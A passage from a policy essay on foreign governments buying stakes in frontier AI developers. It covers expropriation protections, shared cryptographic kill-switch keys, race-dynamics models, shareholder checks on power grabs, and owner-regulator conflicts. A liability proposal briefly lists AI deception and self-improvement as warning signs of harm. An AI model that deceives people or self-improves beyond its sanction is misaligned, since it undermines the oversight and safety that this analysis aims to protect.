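| Protection | Does it exist? | Would the United States accept more of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges | A general welcome for passive investors, but apparently no promise never to nationalise an AI company | Probably, because a pledge costs little |
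| Laws and treaties | A right to compensation, and investment treaties with some countries | Possibly, with an exception for national security |
| Assets held abroad | Many data centres | More data centres, but probably not the newest weights |
| Influential co-owners | Yes | Yes |
| Keys held by several countries | No | Very unlikely |

**Pledges** are the weakest. The next president can ignore one, although breaking it would make foreign investors more cautious about American companies in general.

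**Treaties** protect some of the existing investors much better than others. The trade agreement between Singapore and the United States requires compensation for expropriation and lets investors take claims to international arbitrators, who can award damages even if Congress has changed the law. The UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Norway have no comparable agreement. Even Singapore's agreement has an exception for essential security, which each government judges for itself, so it may not protect investors in the situation they fear.

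**Assets held abroad** mostly protect the country they are in. If the United States nationalised OpenAI, the UAE might seize the chips in Stargate UAE, but it would have no reason to share them with Singapore's Temasek. Bostrom also suggests keeping model weights and other intellectual property outside the host country. This would protect shareholders more, because a government would most want to seize the weights, but for the same reason officials would probably stop the company from exporting them.

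Anthropic already has many influential co-owners, including Amazon, Google and its founders. They would fight a tax that took half of the company, but they might welcome a rule that forced only foreigners to sell if it let them buy the shares cheaply.

**Shared keys** would give foreign countries the most power. Each country would hold a cryptographic key and use it to send regular signed messages to data centres in the United States. The data centres would keep running only while they received messages from enough countries.

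If there were nine countries and the data centres needed four messages, any six countries could stop them by refusing to sign, because only three messages would arrive. Five could not. In general, if there are *M* countries and at least *k* of them must refuse before the data centres stop, the number of messages needed is:

***N* = *M* − *k* + 1**

For nine countries and six refusals, *N* is 9 − 6 + 1, or 4.

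American officials seem very unlikely to agree to this once hospitals or the armed forces relied on the data centres. A stoppage would hurt innocent users, including many in the countries that caused it. An enemy might also stop the data centres by blocking the messages, without stealing any keys. The machines would be on American soil, so American engineers could probably remove the mechanism if they had enough time.

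### Protection against seizure and public oversight

A government's promise to respect investors' property can conflict with its duty to regulate the company, because strict regulation may cost shareholders as much as seizure would.

If regulators halted work on a dangerous new model and the developer's value fell by 30 percent, from $1.5 trillion to $1.05 trillion, foreigners who owned 18 percent would lose $81 billion. A treaty that entitled them to compensation would make the halt very expensive, and officials might let the work continue to avoid the expense. Without a right to compensation for foreign owners, a government could order a halt on weak safety grounds, wait for the shares to fall and then nationalise the company at the lower price.

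A good agreement would treat safety orders and nationalisation differently. It could say that the host government would owe no compensation for a safety order that treats all shareholders alike, but that the price in any later nationalisation would be based on the company's value before the order. An independent panel could check whether the danger was real, though the host government might have to show the panel secret information.

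The stronger protections are harder to reconcile with oversight. If a developer moves its weights and computing abroad so that the US government can't seize them, the government will find it harder to inspect them or shut them down. Foreign key holders could stop a reckless American project, but they couldn't make a company obey an American safety rule. Bostrom says shareholders may need extra safeguards if the government becomes deeply involved in the company. The officials who work inside the company to keep its AI safe would also know best how to take the company over.

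## Whether foreign investment makes AI development more or less safe

A country that buys AI shares for income may also change how fast and how carefully companies build AI. Supporters of foreign investment think it could calm the race between countries, because a rival that shares in the winner's profits has less reason to race or to sabotage the winner. They also hope a company with owners around the world would be harder for a few people to misuse. Critics say that the money speeds up dangerous work and rewards investors for risking other people's lives, and that a government that owns AI shares may regulate AI less.

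There is little direct evidence for either side. No government that could build frontier AI itself is known to own a large part of a foreign developer. The arguments therefore rest mostly on economic models, whose makers chose many of the numbers for illustration.

### A rival's reason to race

Suppose a rival country gains 100 if it builds AGI first and nothing if it comes second. If it has a 20 percent claim on the winner's gain, it gets 20 when it loses, so winning is worth 80 more, rather than 100 more, than losing.

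The claim could change the country's decision about whether to race. Suppose a crash programme costs 27 and raises the country's chance of winning by 30 percentage points. Without the claim, the programme is worth 30 on average, so the country should race, but with the claim it is worth only 24, so the country should not.

But a country that comes second may also have to fear the winner's army. If it values that loss of security at 150, dividends don't make up for it:

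| Situation | If the rival wins | If it loses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shares | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 20% claim on the winner | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 1% claim on the winner | 100 | 1 | 99 |
| No shares, and losing costs 150 in security | 100 | −150 | 250 |
| 20% claim, and losing costs 150 in security | 100 | −130 | 230 |

With a gap of 230, the crash programme is worth 69, so the country races despite its shares. Shares might not prevent sabotage either. The rival would lose its 20 if it ruined the winner's project, but it might accept that loss to remove a threat worth 150.

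Bostrom largely accepts this. He expects China might pursue its own AGI even if it owned many American shares and trusted the United States to respect them, because Washington could still refuse to sell it the best AI. He thinks shares might reduce the urgency or scale of a rival's project "at the margins". They could conceivably matter more if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing risked a catastrophe.

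Assuming a 20 percent claim is also optimistic. It is the most that Bostrom's design might allow one country, and it would cost $300 billion at Anthropic's offering price. Most state holdings of known size are closer to 1 percent. If the rival thinks there is only an even chance that the host country will let it keep the money, the 20 percent claim is worth 10 and the gap is still 90.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) formally models the same idea, using a clause under which AI companies would donate part of an enormous profit. Companies in the model can trade speed for safety. The leader's chance of avoiding disaster is its lead divided by the gap between winning and losing, capped at 100 percent. With a lead of 0.4 and a gap of 1, the chance is 40 percent. If the winner donates 20 percent of its gain to causes that every company values as much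 as its own profit, the gap falls to 0.8 and the chance rises to 50 percent. The model also assumes that losing is never worse than disaster, but a government that fears conquest might think it is.

The finance researcher Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic. In this model of two competitors, a catastrophe hurts both of them equally, whoever causes it. Its size therefore drops out when a competitor compares deploying first with coming second, and the advantage of being first is:

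**(1 − 2*S*) × *π* × *V* − *I***

Here *V* is the value of AGI, *π* is the chance that it is safe, *I* is the cost of the investment and *S* is the loser's share of the prize. The share counts twice because the winner gives up what the loser receives. If the loser receives 20 percent, the winner keeps 80 percent, so the gain from winning rather than losing is 60 percent of the prize. That gain falls to zero only when the prize is split equally.

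Under Tan's formula, a 20 percent share is enough to stop premature deployment only if each side's expected loss from catastrophe is at most a third of the investment. With a $500 billion investment and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the share is enough only if the catastrophe would cost each side no more than about $1.7 trillion, and losing control of AGI could cost far more.

Tan also describes a motive for racing that owning shares doesn't affect. If each government believes its own AI is safer than the other's, each has a reason to race to prevent the other from causing a catastrophe.

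Google's stake in Anthropic provides a little evidence from outside the theoretical models. Google would profit if Anthropic beat it, yet it continues to build its own frontier models and spend heavily on data centres. It might have raced even harder without the stake, but its investment also gave a competitor more money to race with.

If profit-sharing does reduce racing, countries should probably agree on it early. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that share a risk of disaster. When the firms have equal capabilities, they both pause if they are only slightly beyond what is safe, but both race if they are far beyond it.

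### Whether shareholders could stop a seizure of power

A few people who controlled AGI might use it to take over a government. Bostrom thinks this is less likely if an investor-owned company develops AGI than if a secretive national programme does, partly because outsiders can see more of what a company is doing. A listed company has to publish information about its business, and a foreign fund that suspected a plot could sue or alert its own government.

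But shareholders also need the power to act on what they learn. At Anthropic, seven founders control a majority of the general vote, so other shareholders could not remove the founders if they tried to seize power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that ownership would probably not be enough even with stronger voting rights, because a chief executive with AGI might outwit the board and the largest shareholders, collude with them or ignore them. The essay tentatively argues for a government-led project instead, because corporate governance was not designed to control political power.

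Owning shares in several competing developers might offer more protection than owning part of one. If one company's leaders attempted a takeover, the others would have AI of similar strength to help resist it. But having several developers also preserves the race between them.

### The dispute over early investors

Bostrom's proposal led to a long online discussion in 2025. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion. Dai didn't want to contribute to existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Anthropic was worth 1,500 times as much at its public offering, so the investment would have been very profitable even after heavy dilution.

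Dai objected that OGI would legitimise the fortunes of founders and early investors who, in Dai's view, had made the world more dangerous. Bostrom replied that rewards elsewhere in the economy have little to do with existential risk either. He argued for a presumption against retroactively taking money from people who had followed the existing rules, and suggested that those who disapproved could give them less moral praise.

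That is a good reason not to confiscate existing fortunes, but what governments should promise new investors is a separate question. If they guarantee that nobody will take the profits from AGI, more people will be willing to fund risky attempts to build it.

Another participant told Dai that one person's investment was too small to change anything, and that Dai could have invested and criticised the company publicly. Someone else answered that the vast majority of investors had done nothing to counteract the harm.

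One suggestion was to make AI companies pay more for the harm they cause. Under a formula by the economist Robin Hanson, damages would be:

**(*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N***

Under one proposed liability rule, a company whose AI caused harm would owe (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*, where *H* is the harm to victims and *N* is how many of eight warning signs, such as deception or self-improvement, contributed to it. Lawmakers would choose *M* and *F*. If *M* and *H* were each $1 billion, *F* was 2 and three signs contributed, the company would owe $16 billion. Foreign shareholders would bear part of this through a lower share price, which would give them a reason to care about accidents.

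No company could pay the damages for a catastrophe that destroyed civilisation, and nobody would be left to collect them. Tan therefore suggests that developers deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy AGI without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong.

Other participants wanted companies to stop developing AGI altogether. Bostrom agreed that OGI would presumably be the wrong plan for that aim. He thought developers were more likely to succeed in aligning AI, giving it the goals they intended, than governments were to shut it down. If he is wrong and the world needs a long pause, OGI could make one harder to agree on, because millions of shareholders would expect to lose money.

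### Whether buying shares speeds up AI

When a fund buys new shares, as GIC did in Anthropic's funding rounds, the company can spend the money on chips. One participant in the discussion proposed that countries buy only existing shares on the stock market. The sellers would then get the money, and the company would have no more to spend than before.

Buying existing shares gives the company no money directly, but it can raise the share price. Suppose a company plans to issue 750 million new shares at $100 each, which would raise $75 billion. If foreign funds have pushed the price up to $110, the same issue raises $82.5 billion, leaving $7.5 billion more for computing. The higher price also lets the company use fewer shares to pay employees or buy other companies. The investors who sold to the funds have cash to reinvest, and some will put it into other AI companies.

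The participant assumed an efficient market, in which the countries' purchases would not move the price. That is reasonable for a small fund. If GIC had stayed out of Anthropic's public offering, other investors would have taken its place, since they wanted far more shares than the company was selling. The assumption is much less plausible if many governments buy a fifth of the industry between them. Foreign investment large enough to make rivals less eager to race would probably also be large enough to speed up AI.

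The effect also depends on how much the company needs investors. Anthropic has committed to buy very large amounts of computing power, so it will probably sell more shares, while Google can pay for much of its spending out of profits. In the one-company version of OGI, Bostrom expects cheap capital to help AGI Corp buy its competitors. That might slow the race, but cheap capital for several competing companies would probably speed it up.

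More money doesn't necessarily make AI more dangerous, because companies can also spend it on safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on the size of the market.

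### When a government owns what it regulates

OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research organisation, warned in June that a regulator might hesitate to enforce rules that would lower the value of a company the government partly owned. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge raised the same concern about safety rules (The Next Web, *Trump wants the American public to own a piece of OpenAI*). The US government had just asked AI companies to submit their models for testing voluntarily, and a stake would give it another reason not to make the tests compulsory.

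Prospect, a British magazine, cites Norway as a warning. The country has become more environmentally sustainable, but it remains committed to developing its fossil fuel industry and still licenses oil and gas projects in the Arctic.

Norway's example suggests that governments are reluctant to restrict an industry that makes them rich, but it doesn't isolate the effect of owning shares. Norway got its money from producing oil and would have had reasons to protect the industry even if it had never bought any shares.

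The US government likewise has a financial interest in AI companies without owning them, because it taxes their profits. If a company makes $100 billion in profit and pays the full federal rate, the government gets $21 billion. If the company distributed the rest to shareholders, a 5 percent stake would bring the government about $4 billion more, an increase of less than a fifth. The 50 percent stake in Sanders's plan would bring it $39.5 billion on top of the tax, almost tripling what it receives.

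Still, a conflict of interest over AI could be worse than one over oil or banking. Scenarica points out in *The Shareholder's Brake* that a bank's owner and its regulator both want the bank to stay healthy. But an AI regulator sometimes has to stop a company from selling a finished product, as the US government did with its June order to Anthropic, and the owners immediately lose money when that happens.

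A foreign state can oppose international safety rules, though it can't relax American ones. If a treaty to pause frontier development would halve the price of AI shares, the finance minister of a country that had bought them as a hedge would have a strong reason to argue against signing. Norway's sovereign wealth fund has less of a conflict because it spreads its money across thousands of companies, so a catastrophe would cost it far more than one developer's success could earn.

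Rules could limit the conflict between a government's roles as owner and regulator. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* proposes separating the two roles and giving partly public companies no exemption from safety rules or legal liability. A government could also use its shares to make a company more careful. Sanders wants the American fund to use its votes to win board seats and block harmful decisions, according to The Next Web. Using shares this way would work only if the officials in charge cared more about safety than about the share price.

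### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | How it might reduce danger | How it might add danger |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the leading companies | Rivals get part of the winner's profit | Capital is cheaper, and more people oppose a pause |
| A jointly owned international project | One developer can slow down without losing a race | A few leaders control the strongest AI |
| A developer owned by a coalition | No single country controls all frontier AI | Another competitor joins the race |
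| Capital traded for chips and access | Host countries can shut down some data centres | Companies get more computing, at more sites they have to guard |
| Stakes for countries that cannot pay | Recipients can agree to safety rules in return | Very little, if companies donate existing shares |

The effect of foreign investment on safety differs most between a joint project and a coalition's own developer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI laboratories that compete for a prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe.

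| Laboratories | Chance of catastrophe in the model |
|---|---|
| Two racing | 53% |
| Three racing | 75% |
| Four or five racing | 81% |
| Three that follow a common limit on research | 6% |

The 75 percent figure is an assumption from another group's scenario, and the other figures depend on it. When Gan starts from 25 percent instead, a common limit reduces the risk to about 4 percent. The direction of the results is therefore more informative than their size.

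A joint project could set its own pace, especially under MacAskill's ban on large training runs outside it. But if China stayed out and raced, the 53 percent for two competitors would be a better comparison than the 6 percent. The project would also fully combine the roles of owner and regulator, because the governments that profited from it would decide when its AI was safe. If its engineers made a serious mistake, there would be no other frontier developer to notice it or offer an alternative.

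Governments could limit the pace of research without joint ownership. In September 2026, six American AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. Gan finds that such an agreement would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from moving faster. Sharing the prize would help more. When Gan halves the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain, the risk falls from 75 to 49 percent. Foreign shareholders would lower the risk in this way only if they reduced what the companies' leaders could gain by winning.

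A coalition's developer would add a competitor to the race, but each additional competitor matters less once there are many. In the model, the risk is the same with five laboratories as with four because the laboratories are already doing as much research as they can. Several American and Chinese companies are racing now, so one more might not add much danger.

The new developer could also try to be more cautious than its rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer can sometimes improve matters. *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* reaches a less hopeful conclusion, because a safe developer can compete with dangerous products only after other companies have released them. In Gan's model, if one of three laboratories keeps to the common limit while the other two choose their own pace, the risk falls from 75 to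 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that the same limit on all three would achieve.

Leicht's coalition would probably not show that much restraint. Its members would be spending $500 billion to catch up with American companies, and any delay would keep them dependent on those companies for longer.
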